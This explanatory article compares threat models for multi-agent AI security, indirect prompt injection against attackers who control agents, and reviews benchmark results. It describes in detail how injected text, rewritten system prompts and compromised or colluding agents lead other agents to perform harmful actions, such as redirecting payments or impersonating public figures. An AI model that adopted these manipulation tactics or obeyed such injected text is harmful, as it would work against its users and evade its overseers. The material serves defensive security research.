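# Threat models for AI agent security: attackers who influence agents and attackers who control them

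## What separates influencing an agent from controlling it?

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what the attacker can do, and what the attacker cannot do. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because a claim that a system is safe means little unless we know which attackers it is safe from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) bases both the choice of safeguards and any claim that they are adequate on the threat model.

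Most research on the security of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, assumes an indirect attacker, who can change what an agent reads but not the agent itself. A smaller body of work assumes a controlling attacker, who decides what some of the agents say and do. The choice of threat model matters most for systems built from several agents, because a design that copes well with misleading text may still fail when the attacker controls one of its agents. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026), which presents a method for designing such systems automatically, argues that designers should plan for the controlling attacker.

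### Agents, tools and an invoice desk

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to search the web, open a file or send an email. A system prompt is the standing text a developer gives the model before any task to set the agent's role and limits. When several agents share a task, one of them, usually called the orchestrator, often manages the rest. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, describes an orchestrator that turns the user's request into a plan, assigns each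 step to a suitable agent and keeps a record of progress.

Suppose a company's accounts department runs three agents. The Reader opens emailed invoices and extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The Planner, the managing agent, receives an employee's request to pay the week's bills, starts the Reader and decides which invoices to approve. Only the Payer can send money, and its system prompt limits it to payments the Planner has approved. Anyone can email the company an invoice, and the system has to allow this to be useful.

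A little notation helps to show where an attacker can get in. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, a test suite for attacks that spread from agent to agent, write the message m that an agent produces as

m = π(I, P, M, T)

Here π is the language model's way of turning inputs into outputs, I is the instruction from a user or another agent, P is the agent's profile (the role the system prompt gives it), M is its memory, and T is its set of tools. Attackers differ in which of these they tamper with.

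A threat model for the invoice desk has four parts: the attacker's goal, abilities, knowledge and budget. The goal is theft, which is typical of the field. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, found that 30 of 37 works studied attacks on integrity, mostly attempts to hijack an agent's actions or its goal. The abilities are what the attacker can change, such as an invoice or a system prompt, and the knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system. The budget, f, is the largest number of agents the attacker controls, which is zero for an indirect attacker.

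An attacker's knowledge of a system and ability to change it vary independently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole design of the system, including the prompt templates and the format of tool calls. (This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.) The attacker is still indirect, because they control neither the user's input nor the system prompt. Kavathekar and colleagues assume nearly the reverse, an attacker who can rewrite an agent's system prompt but knows nothing of the model's parameters. Chu also distinguishes attackers by persistence, since one who gets a single attempt differs from one who can keep trying for months.

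### From one line in an invoice to a group of colluding agents

The weakest attacker the invoice desk faces is someone who can send an email. The attacker puts text in an invoice that tells whatever software reads it to use a different bank account. This is prompt injection, which means writing text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It is "indirect" when the agent fetches the material containing the text. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) stresses that this attacker never interacts with the model, and compares the result to the "confused deputy" in classical computer security, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its high privileges. The attacker has no access to the company's bank account but the Payer does, so the attack works only if the Reader passes on the false details, the Planner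 approves them and the Payer acts on them. It can fail at each step.

According to Chu, a model may follow instructions in an invoice because most agents do not enforce the order of authority that developers intend. In that order, developers come first, followed by the operator who runs the system, the user, and finally the environment (web pages, documents and anything else the tools return). Text from a tool enters the model's context beside text from the user, and the model may treat it as part of the task. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion".

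A more powerful attacker can write into the user's request, perhaps because the employee pastes in a paragraph from an untrusted source or because the attacker has the employee's login. This is direct prompt injection. Kavathekar and colleagues model it as a malicious instruction appended to a genuine request, and they test a variant in which the added phrase attributes the request to somebody in authority. This attacker is better placed than the invoice sender, because a user ranks above the environment and the Planner has good reason to do what users ask.

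"Direct" in "direct prompt injection" describes how the text reaches the agent. An attacker who uses it is still an indirect attacker, one who influences the Planner without controlling it, because the developer's system prompt is unchanged and the Planner can still refuse. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) makes the same distinction. It tests direct and indirect injection in settings separate from its main experiments, in which one agent is itself the adversary.

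The next attacker sits on the connection between two agents and changes messages in transit, while both agents' instructions stay the same. The Reader extracts the right account number, the attacker swaps it, and the Planner receives the wrong one. In An and colleagues' notation, the attacker applies their own function to m after the Reader produces it.

An attacker who overwrites an agent's system prompt replaces P. If that agent is the Planner, it now works to get a certain invoice paid but otherwise behaves as usual, and the Payer receives what looks like an ordinary approval from its legitimate manager. An attacker who overwrites the Payer's prompt needs nothing else, because the Payer controls the money. Nöther and colleagues exclude such cases from their 2025 benchmark as trivial, counting only attacks in which the hostile agent cannot perform the harmful action by itself. For the invoice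 desk, the remaining question is whether an attacker who controls the Reader or the Planner can get the Payer to pay.

A more powerful attacker chooses an agent's outputs directly, so no model can misunderstand or refuse the attacker's orders. The hostile Reader can also lie selectively, giving the Planner the genuine account number and the Payer a false one. In distributed computing, an agent that may behave in any way, including this one, is called Byzantine. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) allows for agents that send different messages to different neighbours. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) excludes this behaviour for simplicity, along with forged identities and suppressed messages, so its hostile agents must tell everyone the same thing.

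At the highest level of control, the attacker controls several agents and coordinates them. If the Reader and the Planner collude, neither can serve as a check on the other, and the Payer sees two sources that agree. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that cybersecurity usually assumes this worst case, in which one powerful adversary controls all compromised machines. Anand and Pappas (2026) build a small version of it in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Their honest agents try to agree on a number, and they assign some hostile agents to drag the others upwards and some to drag them downwards, so that the honest agents split.

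Once collusion is possible, a threat model depends heavily on the budget f, which papers set in different ways. In *MaMa* the attacker may overwrite ε agents, and ε is one in most of the experiments. An and colleagues also stop at one, arguing that a larger hostile share could break the guarantees that distributed systems offer. Lee and colleagues instead allow each well-behaved agent at most F bad neighbours, however many bad agents there are in the whole network. A budget of one is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the group, and on the invoice desk it is a third of the system.

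### Where the line falls

An attacker who can overwrite an agent's system prompt controls the agent rather than influencing it indirectly. With less access, the attacker's text competes with instructions from the developer and the user, and the attack works only if the model follows the attacker's text. A controlling attacker either sets the agent's standing instructions or replaces the model altogether.

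Messages altered in transit are hard to classify. An attacker who swaps an account number in a message to the Planner has only influenced the Planner, because it keeps its own instructions. Whether the attacker controls the Reader depends on how much of its output they can replace. If they can replace all of it, the other agents cannot distinguish the result from a hostile Reader, and the difference hardly matters because this Reader can only report. Tampering with the Payer's outgoing messages gains the attacker much less, because the Payer's power lies in its payment tool, which the tampering does not reach. It seems reasonable to count full replacement of an agent's outputs as control, and an occasional altered message as influence.

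The distinction between influence and control also concerns what the attacker starts with, which may be less than what they end up with. A well-crafted invoice can make the Reader act for the thief, and Nöther and colleagues (in the 2025 benchmark) list prompt injection among the ways an agent might become adversarial. Experiments under an indirect threat model therefore measure how often an agent is compromised, while those under a controlling threat model start with a compromised agent and measure what happens next.

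### What papers mean by "compromised"

Papers that assume a controlling attacker use the same terms ("compromised", "malicious", "faulty", "Byzantine") but implement control in different ways. The most common method is to change an agent's instructions and let the model generate the outputs. Kavathekar and colleagues add hostile text to the system prompt, and the 2025 benchmark tells one agent to keep playing its role while it manipulates the others. The alternative is to choose the agent's outputs directly. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) study a game in which four agents earn the top payoff only if all of them cooperate. Their hostile player bypasses the language model and follows a fixed script, announcing cooperation in every round and then defecting.

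*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares influence and control on the same systems, with one faulty agent at a time. One method rewrites an agent's profile so that it keeps its job but slips in errors that are hard to notice. The other leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences of each message. With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, inserted errors lowered the average task score by 12.1 points and rewritten profiles lowered it by 11.4. The rewritten agents sometimes produced no errors, and over a long exchange they tended to lose track of their hostile instructions and accept other agents' corrections. With GPT-4o, which follows instructions better, rewritten profiles did more damage, lowering the score by 18.2 points compared with 11.3 for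 inserted errors.

Both models are now old, but the lesson about method still holds. An agent with changed instructions is only as dangerous as its model is obedient and skilful, so the same "compromise" grows stronger when the model improves. The GPT-4o result doesn't show that rewriting instructions gives an attacker more power than choosing outputs, because the inserted errors came at a fixed rate, and an attacker free to choose any output could have chosen the same errors the rewritten GPT-4o agents made. Tests with changed instructions or one fixed script therefore give only a lower bound on what a controlling attacker can achieve. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that their hostile agents push towards extreme values, which the defence they test discards by design, and that a subtler attacker might get past it.

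"Byzantine" is the most loosely used term. Kavathekar and colleagues use it for an agent that gives inconsistent or nonsensical answers, which they consider easier to detect than a persuasive liar, and they create this agent by changing its system prompt. Berdoz and colleagues define Byzantine agents as free to propose any value, but in practice prompt them with the secret goal of preventing agreement. Lee and colleagues include agents with no attacker involved, such as a weak model that follows the protocol but gets the sum wrong.

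| Work | What the experimenters do to the agent | How many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Add hostile instructions to the system prompt | One, or a group |
| Nöther and colleagues, *MaMa* | Overwrite the agent's instructions | One in most tests |
| An and colleagues | Rewrite the profile, or change messages in transit | One |
| Huang and colleagues | Rewrite the profile, or insert errors into messages | One |
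| Berdoz and colleagues | Prompt the agent to prevent agreement | One to four, beside eight honest agents |
| Anand and Pappas | Prompt the agent with an assigned target | A rising number, beside fifteen honest agents |
| El Mir and colleagues | Replace the model with a fixed script | One or two of four |
| Lee and colleagues | Include one adversary and two weak models that err honestly | Three of seven |

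A success rate from one row does not apply to another. What "the system tolerates one compromised agent" means depends on what that agent was free to do.

### Older versions of the same distinction

Other fields classified their attackers decades ago. In distributed computing, a machine with a crash fault stops, and the rest must continue without it. A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, and protocols that tolerate it need more machines and more messages. Anand and Pappas recount the classical result that N fully connected machines can guarantee exact agreement despite B Byzantine ones only if N is at least 3B + 1. Cryptography makes a similar distinction for computations that several parties carry out together on private data. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious party departs from the protocol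 whenever that helps it.

Both fields thus have a mild assumption and a severe one. The controlling attacker corresponds to the severe one, but the indirect attacker has no close counterpart in either field. An honest machine in a classical protocol may receive a false value from a neighbour, but it keeps running the same program. A language model that receives a false message may start to behave differently, and in the bad case it starts working for the attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that the real attacker among agents may be a growing coalition, in which compromised agents persuade others to join. A budget of f then fixes only the number of agents the attacker holds at the start. They regard Byzantine fault tolerance and secure multi-party computation as foundations, but place agents that converse in free-form language outside the threat models of both.

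### The claim that designers should assume control

In the introduction to *MaMa*, Nöther and colleagues argue that threat models with indirect attackers are valuable for assessing risk but not enough for designing a system that must withstand the worst case. Worst-case design means choosing the system that does best under the most damaging attack the threat model allows. For that purpose they want "a strictly stronger adversary", one who overwrites the instructions of some agents and coordinates them towards a harmful end. They say systems that stay safe under this attacker are "likely to generalize to weaker adversaries and rare failures".

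To measure its present risk, a company can send its invoice desk a thousand hostile invoices and count how often money leaves. If it never does, the desk may be well arranged, or this year's model may just happen to ignore text of that kind, and the count doesn't show which. If the company instead assumes that the Planner already works for the thief, it can't rely on the Planner's good sense. Only the arrangement of the desk can help, for example a separate agent that compares each payment with a list of known suppliers. The hope about rare failures rests on similar reasoning, because a Planner that approves a payment after hallucinating an order looks to the Payer much like one that approves it out of malice.

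The paper notes that its attacker would need far more access than the attackers in earlier work, which limits its real-world threat, and a company may not want to pay for protection against an unlikely attack. "Likely to generalize" is a prediction that experiments have to confirm. "Strictly stronger" also needs care, because the attacker in the formal threat model may change up to ε agents but not the tools or the links between agents, while the sender of a hostile invoice works entirely through what a tool returns.

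## Is an attacker who controls agents always the stronger one?

Nöther and colleagues call an attacker who controls agents "strictly stronger" than one who can only influence them indirectly. The argument for this relies on conditions that real systems often don't meet, mainly because one piece of text can reach several agents at once.

### Why control includes everything injected text can do

Suppose one thief emails the invoice desk a document that makes the Reader report a false account number, while a second thief controls the Reader outright. The second thief can have the Reader send the same message that the document would have produced. The Planner and the Payer then receive the same messages, so they make the same payment. In this way, the second thief can copy anything the first achieves through the Reader. The second thief also has options that perhaps no invoice could produce,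 such as having the Reader work correctly for six months and then send one false report.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, worked out a formal version of this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state s. Their attacker cannot touch the agent but can alter what it sees, replacing the true state s with a false one, h(s), within a limit on the size of the change. The agent then acts as if it had a different policy:

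π_h(· | s) = π(· | h(s))

An attacker who alters an agent's observations can produce only some of all possible policies, and the worst attack produces the one among these with the lowest expected reward. This set of policies can be very small. An agent that takes the same action whatever it sees will do so even when its observations are false, but an attacker who controls it can make it do anything.

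The same reasoning applies to language-model agents. Let K be a set of agents, Π the set of all the ways those agents could behave, and B the set of behaviours that injected text can produce in them. Let H(b) be the expected harm when they behave in way b. Since B is a subset of Π, and a maximum cannot fall when the set grows,

max H(b) over b in B ≤ max H(b) over b in Π

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves that a most harmful attacker always exists in its setting. If the honest agents' policies are fixed, the attacker can treat those agents as part of the environment, and finding the most harmful behaviour becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

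The inequality uses ≤ rather than < because the extra options that come with controlling an agent don't always let an attacker do more harm. If the Payer reads invoices itself, and a well-written invoice can make it send the whole balance, then controlling the Payer doesn't make the worst case any worse.

To imitate a hijacked agent, an attacker who controls agents also has to see what those agents see, because a hijacked agent adapts its answers to its task. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) assumes that the attacker can read the controlled agents' system prompts and the subtasks they receive, and can set their responses arbitrarily.

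Finally, both sides of the inequality must use the same measure of harm. A well-known example from cryptography shows what happens otherwise. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, explain that a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not necessarily secure against semi-honest ones, even though semi-honest parties follow the rules. The reason is a technicality. A protocol counts as secure if an attacker gains no more from it than from an ideal version in which a trusted party does the computation. In the ideal version, a malicious attacker may change its input but a semi-honest one may not, so the protocol has to meet a stricter standard against the weaker attacker. The anomaly disappears if semi-honest attackers may change their inputs too.

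A company might make a similar mistake with agents if it tested its invoice desk against a hostile Planner by counting stolen payments, then concluded that the desk was safe from hostile invoices. An attacker could write an invoice to leak the list of suppliers, which the tests didn't measure.

### The attacker in the MaMa paper

Nöther and colleagues describe a system as a triple, a = (A, T, G). A is the set of agents, each with a name, a short description, a system message and some assigned tools. T is the set of tools, and G is the communication graph, which records which agents can message each other directly. The attacker starts from the benign system, a_β, and looks for the attacked system, a_α, that solves

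minimise E[s(τ)] over a_α, subject to dist(a_α, a_β) ≤ ε

An episode τ consists of all the messages and tool calls that occur while the system works on a task. In the experiments, a judge model assigns the safety score s(τ) on a scale from one to five, with five the safest. The expectation E averages over the tasks and the models' randomness. The distance between two systems is the number of agents that differ, or infinity if the tools or the graph differ. The attacker may therefore rewrite up to ε agents but nothing else, and picks the attack that makes the system least safe on average.

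The attacker chooses which agents to rewrite and what they will do, so an attacker who can rewrite only one agent always picks the one that can do the most damage. Raising the budget ε only gives the attacker more options, so it can never improve worst-case safety.

A hostile invoice doesn't change any agent, so this formula doesn't represent it directly. If the invoice does its damage only through the Reader, the formula still covers it indirectly, because an attacker who rewrote the Reader could do the same damage. But a poisoned supplier record could mislead both the Planner and a second agent that checks the Planner's decisions. An attacker with ε = 1 can corrupt only one of them and has to get past the other, so the poisoned record may do more harm than any attack the formula allows. Nöther and colleagues leave it to future work to consider attackers who alter tools or communication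 links.

There is also an ambiguity in the other direction. An agent's definition includes its assigned tools, so a literal interpretation would let the attacker give the Reader the payment tool, but in the experiments the attacker supplies only new instructions. The two interpretations give very different results for a design whose safety depends on the Reader having no access to money.

### One document, five agents

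Now suppose that five agents all read the same document, and that the designer has made the system safe against any one controlled agent. A poisoned document hijacks each agent with probability 0.3. If the agents fail independently, the probability that it hijacks exactly k of them is

C(5, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from five. This gives 17% for no agents and 36% for exactly one. In the remaining 47% of cases the document hijacks two or more, which is beyond what the designer planned for. It hijacks a majority, three or more, 16% of the time.

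If instead all five run the same model, and the text either works on that model or doesn't, all five are hijacked 30% of the time and none are otherwise. The average number of hijacked agents is 1.5 in both cases, but the risks are quite different. The middle column below shows a mixture in which half of the documents affect all five agents alike and the other half affect each agent independently.

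| Agents hijacked | Independent failures | Half and half | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| Two or more | 47% | 39% | 30% |
| Three or more (a majority) | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| All five | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

Shared failure lowers the risk in some designs and raises it in others, and it does the most damage in designs that use several agents to check one another. If hijacking any one of five agents is enough to cause the harm, running the same model in all of them cuts the risk from 83% to 30%. If the system acts on a majority vote, shared failure nearly doubles the risk, and if all five agents must agree, it raises the risk more than a hundredfold.

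A controlling attacker usually gets one agent, but in every column the document has a substantial chance of hijacking more than one. In this example, the sender of a document has a 16% to 30% chance of taking over a majority of the five agents without any access to the system, which would be impossible for an attacker limited to one agent.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of agent software, makes a similar comparison using measurements from groups of agents that run on different models and face injected text. With seven agents, the probability of compromise was 0.86 when any one agent's proposal was enough to trigger an action, and 0.48 when at least half of the agents had to propose the same action.

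If the seven agents failed independently and with equal probability, an 86% chance that at least one fails would mean that each fails about 25% of the time, and four or more would fail together only about 7% of the time. Unequal probabilities would make the 7% figure even lower. The actual figure of 48% suggests that the same attacks tended to work on several agents at once, even though the models differed.

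### Do agents fail together?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the danger "monoculture collapse". One hostile prompt can trigger every agent built on the same model, and their output then looks reliable because the agents agree with each other.

The most direct evidence comes from a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with injected text (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

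The researchers then reran a sample of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again on the same model at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a text has a 1 in 200 chance of fooling a given copy, but at least a 1 in 2 chance if it has already fooled another copy. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 or more, which is the correlation used for the middle column of the table. This estimate is rough because the 1 in 200 figure includes many poor attempts.

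*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of teams of models that estimate quantities, suggests why copies of one model fail together only part of the time. One part of each answer's error comes from the question and is shared by every copy of the model, and the other part comes from random sampling. The random parts of two teammates' errors were practically uncorrelated (correlations between −0.010 and +0.032). By analogy, a hostile text has the same chance of working on every copy of a model, and sampling determines the outcome separately for each copy.

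Running the agents on different models is not a complete remedy, because different models also make the same mistakes. In the estimation study, the average errors of two different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

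It is less clear whether choosing models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they shared characteristics or were more accurate. In the estimation study, however, models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families. If more accurate models do share more of their errors, the problem may grow as models improve.

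The attack data suggest the same pattern as these honest mistakes, although the two could have differed. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

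In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by giving six models the same 630 combinations of task and injected text. The text tried to make the agent click a link or button, and it succeeded 13% of the time with GPT-5 and 43% with DeepSeek-R1. Of the attacks that hijacked GPT-5, 88.8% also hijacked DeepSeek-R1, so about 11.5% of all attacks hijacked both. If the two models had failed independently, 5.6% would have.

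Most attacks that succeeded against the strongest model also succeeded against the weaker ones. Adding DeepSeek-R1 as a second check to a system that already relies on GPT-5 therefore lowers the risk only from 13% to 11.5%, whereas adding GPT-5 to a system that relies on DeepSeek-R1 lowers it a lot.

Mixing models also leaves some shared weaknesses. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that different models may read the same misleading context or depend on the same tool interface, and an attacker who corrupts either one reaches every model that uses it.

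### Hostile agents that refuse or fumble

The inequality assumes an attacker who can make an agent do anything. Most experiments instead give a model hostile instructions, and the model may refuse them or carry them out badly.

Nöther and colleagues tried six models as the author of the hostile instructions in a travel-planning environment, and averaged the safety score over the five strongest attacks each model found. The score was 2.2 with Gemma 3 27B and 2.4 with Qwen3 32B, but 3.9 with GPT-5-mini and 4.84 with Mistral 7B, which did hardly any damage. The damage depended on the model even though the attacker in the formula was the same every time. They used Qwen3 32B for the main experiments because of the refusal mechanisms in other models. An attack can also fail because of the agent that receives the instructions. In the attacking model's prompt, the researchers warn that agents may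 keep treating their original task as the main priority.

This means the containment argument does not hold for test results. Control permits all the behaviours that a tested attacker produces and all those that injected text produces, but neither set has to contain the other. A skilled person may write an invoice that makes the Reader do more harm than a clumsy model causes by rewriting the Reader's instructions. A system that passes tests with hostile agents may still fail against injected text, and only a test with injected text will reveal that failure.

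Wang and colleagues come closer to the attacker in the definition by searching for the most damaging responses. Their attacker writes several candidates, tries them on its own imitation of the target system, and revises them based on the results. They call this solution approximate, so the true worst case may still be more damaging than what they measured.

### Collusion and position

The containment argument also explains why security engineers usually assume that all compromised machines collude. Colluding agents can do anything that separate hostile agents can, and they can also share information and plan together. If rival thieves controlled the Reader and the Planner, they would probably name different bank accounts, and the Payer might notice the mismatch. A single thief who controlled both would have them name the same account.

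A defender can rarely rule out collusion by watching the agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate in ways that look just like normal interaction, even to an observer who sees every message. Agents hijacked by the same document may not even need to exchange messages to coordinate, because they have received the same instructions.

Li and colleagues fix the set of hostile agents at the start of each episode, which rules out the growing coalitions that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe.

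How much an attacker gains from one agent depends on that agent's position in the system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose describing attackers by their position in the agent graph, which determines the agents they can influence directly or indirectly, and by how widely the effects spread. A controlled agent's messages can serve as injected text for whoever reads them. For example, some of the responses that Wang and colleagues generate contain explicit instructions to the managing agent. In one *MaMa* example, the Planner is the natural target because it can send unfiltered orders to agents that act on the world. Once the design includes a safety agent that filters those orders, the attacker is limited to weaker attacks on the acting agents.

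Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that one well-placed agent can influence the others in a system. They had four agents assess job applicants over several rounds, and each agent received the others' assessments. When they gave one agent hostile instructions to favour stereotypical candidates, the bias spread to the rest and persisted after they removed the hostile agent. Using a mixture of models did not solve the problem.

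The attacker in the *MaMa* paper picks the best position, which real attackers often can't do. A company that supplies one outside agent controls only that agent. If the agent just translates foreign invoices for the Reader, the company may be in a worse position to attack than a stranger whose email goes straight to the Planner.

### The form in which the claim is true

Suppose a controlling attacker and an indirect attacker target the same system, with the same tools, communication links and tasks, and harm is measured the same way for both. Let K be the set of agents that the controlling attacker holds for the whole run, choosing all their outputs and seeing everything they see. Let R be the set of agents that read the indirect attacker's text directly. If every agent in R is also in K, the controlling attacker can do at least as much harm as the indirect one. By the copying argument from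 the invoice desk, the controlling attacker can have each agent in R do what it would have done after reading the text, so all the other agents receive the same messages as they would under the indirect attack.

R can leave out any agent that reads the text but doesn't change its behaviour in response. If the text changes the behaviour of any agent outside K, the argument no longer applies, and either attacker may be stronger.

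A system that stays safe whatever any f of its agents do will therefore also withstand injected text that changes the behaviour of at most f agents. In the five-agent example with f = 1, that covers 53% of cases if the agents fail independently and 70% if they fail together. Covering every case would require f = 5, which leaves no honest agent to rely on. Li and colleagues observe that treating all the other agents as potential enemies can produce overly conservative strategies, because an attacker is unlikely to control them all. That is reasonable if the attacker has to take over agents one at a time, but a document that all five agents read can hijack them all at once.

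## How much more harm does a compromised agent do than injected text?

An attacker who fully controls an agent can do at least as much harm as text that changes only that agent's behaviour, but this doesn't establish how large the difference is. The attackers that researchers build also usually fall short of full control. A few groups have tested both kinds of attacker against the same systems. Compromised agents usually succeeded more often than injected text in one benchmark and less often in another, but none of the experiments gave the two attackers quite equal chances.

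### Three attackers in five workplaces

The most direct comparison comes from BAD-ACTS, a 2025 benchmark by Nöther and colleagues. It simulates five settings where agents plan trips, serve as a personal assistant, produce financial articles, write software, or debate the answer to a question. Only certain agents have the important tools. In the personal assistant setting, for example, only the Bank agent can transfer money.

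The researchers compiled 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files or buying something without permission. An attack succeeds if the system performs the action the attacker wants. The researchers checked this by searching tool calls and messages for keywords. This method agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 100 runs, compared with 80% for a language model acting as judge.

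The compromised agent has up to 50 turns to persuade the other agents to perform the harmful action. A weaker attacker adds one sentence to the user's request, telling the system to ignore its instructions and perform the action. The weakest attacker inserts a sentence into a tool's output. That sentence tells the agent reading it to pass an order to the agent that can perform the action, so the attack usually has to get past two agents.

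Six models faced all three attackers, with these success rates:

| Model | Compromised agent | Text in the user's request | Text in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama-8b | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

The compromised agent did best on five of the six models, and the three attackers did about equally well on Qwen3. The compromised agent averaged 61% over the six models, and the other two attackers averaged 52% and 35%.

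Each figure is a plain average over the workplaces. The last column covers four workplaces and the others cover five, because the debaters have no tools to corrupt. Without the debates in any column, the rates for Qwen3 become 46.9%, 40.5% and 37.6%. The near tie on that model therefore came largely from the debates, where a hostile Qwen3 agent succeeded only 13% of the time. Excluding the debates also raises the average for compromised agents over all six models to 64%, but doesn't change the other averages.

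Nöther and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack. This is hard to interpret for compromised agents because the hostile agent runs on the same model as the others. When Llama-70b replaces Llama-8b, the attacker may become more persuasive, or the other agents may become more obedient. The injected text helps separate these explanations because its wording stays the same whichever model reads it. When the text was placed in the user's request, its success rate rose by 12 points between the two Llama models, almost as much as the 14-point rise for the compromised agent. Much of the compromised agent's increase therefore probably comes from the other agents becoming more obedient.

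### Where injected text did better

The paper's summary says that compromised agents are much more effective than injected text. The picture is less uniform when we average the six models within each workplace:

| Workplace | Compromised agent | Text in the user's request | Text in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 72% | 53% | 29% |
| Software | 71% | 58% | 21% |
| Financial articles | 69% | 40% | 36% |
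| Debate | 50% | 52% | no tools |
| Personal assistant | 45% | 56% | 52% |

Injected text in the user's request succeeded more often than the compromised agent in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and workplace. Some of these margins are tiny, but six of the 11 cases come from the personal assistant, where text in the request did better on every model. Text in tool output succeeded more often than the compromised agent only in the personal assistant, on four of the six models. With Qwen3, text in tool output succeeded 73.5% of the time and the compromised agent 20.4%. With Mistral, the figures were 79.4% and 53.7%.

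How the personal assistant receives its work may explain part of this. Its Planner asks a Note agent to fetch a note that lists its tasks, rather than getting them directly from the user, so genuine orders reach the Planner through a tool, just as the attacker's text can. In the software company, the managing agent takes its task from the user's request, and text in tool output did worst there, at 21%. If an invoice desk took its instructions from a shared document, anyone who could edit that document would be in a similarly strong position.

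The hostile agents may also have had wrong information about their colleagues. In the personal assistant, the paper's printed instructions for hostile agents describe colleagues from the travel-planning workplace, such as an agent that books tickets. The hostile Planner's instructions list the right colleagues and then the wrong ones. If the researchers ran these instructions as printed, the hostile agents may have wasted turns on colleagues that didn't exist. The attacker's weakness would then partly explain the reversal, along with the system's vulnerability.

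In the debates, all five agents work on the same question, so text added to the question can influence every agent, while the compromised agent is only one of the five. Injected text did better than the compromised agent on three of the six models, with the widest gap on Qwen3 (40.7% against 13.0%). The containment argument doesn't apply to such cases.

### Better access or more effort?

Even where the compromised agent did better than the injected text, the reason is unclear because the agent had two advantages. Its colleagues received its messages as those of a teammate, which gave it better access. It also made more effort, since it could write new text to suit the conversation and try again if a colleague did not cooperate, while the injected text was one fixed sentence with the harmful action filled in.

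One run from the travel workplace shows what the extra effort can achieve. The attacker wanted the system to impersonate Barack Obama in a message to the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. The compromised agent, whose job was to recommend restaurants and sights, began with an ordinary four-day itinerary. After the other agents had booked the tickets and tables, it offered to contact public figures who might enhance the trip. It then asked the Messaging agent for an invitation "in the style of Barack Obama" to an environmental discussion, and the Messaging agent sent it. The compromised agent could wait for a suitable moment and invent a reason that fit the task, which isn't possible with a fixed injected sentence.

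Nöther and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in skill, writing that agents are "much more effective in manipulation tasks than static attacks". Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, because access and effort changed together.

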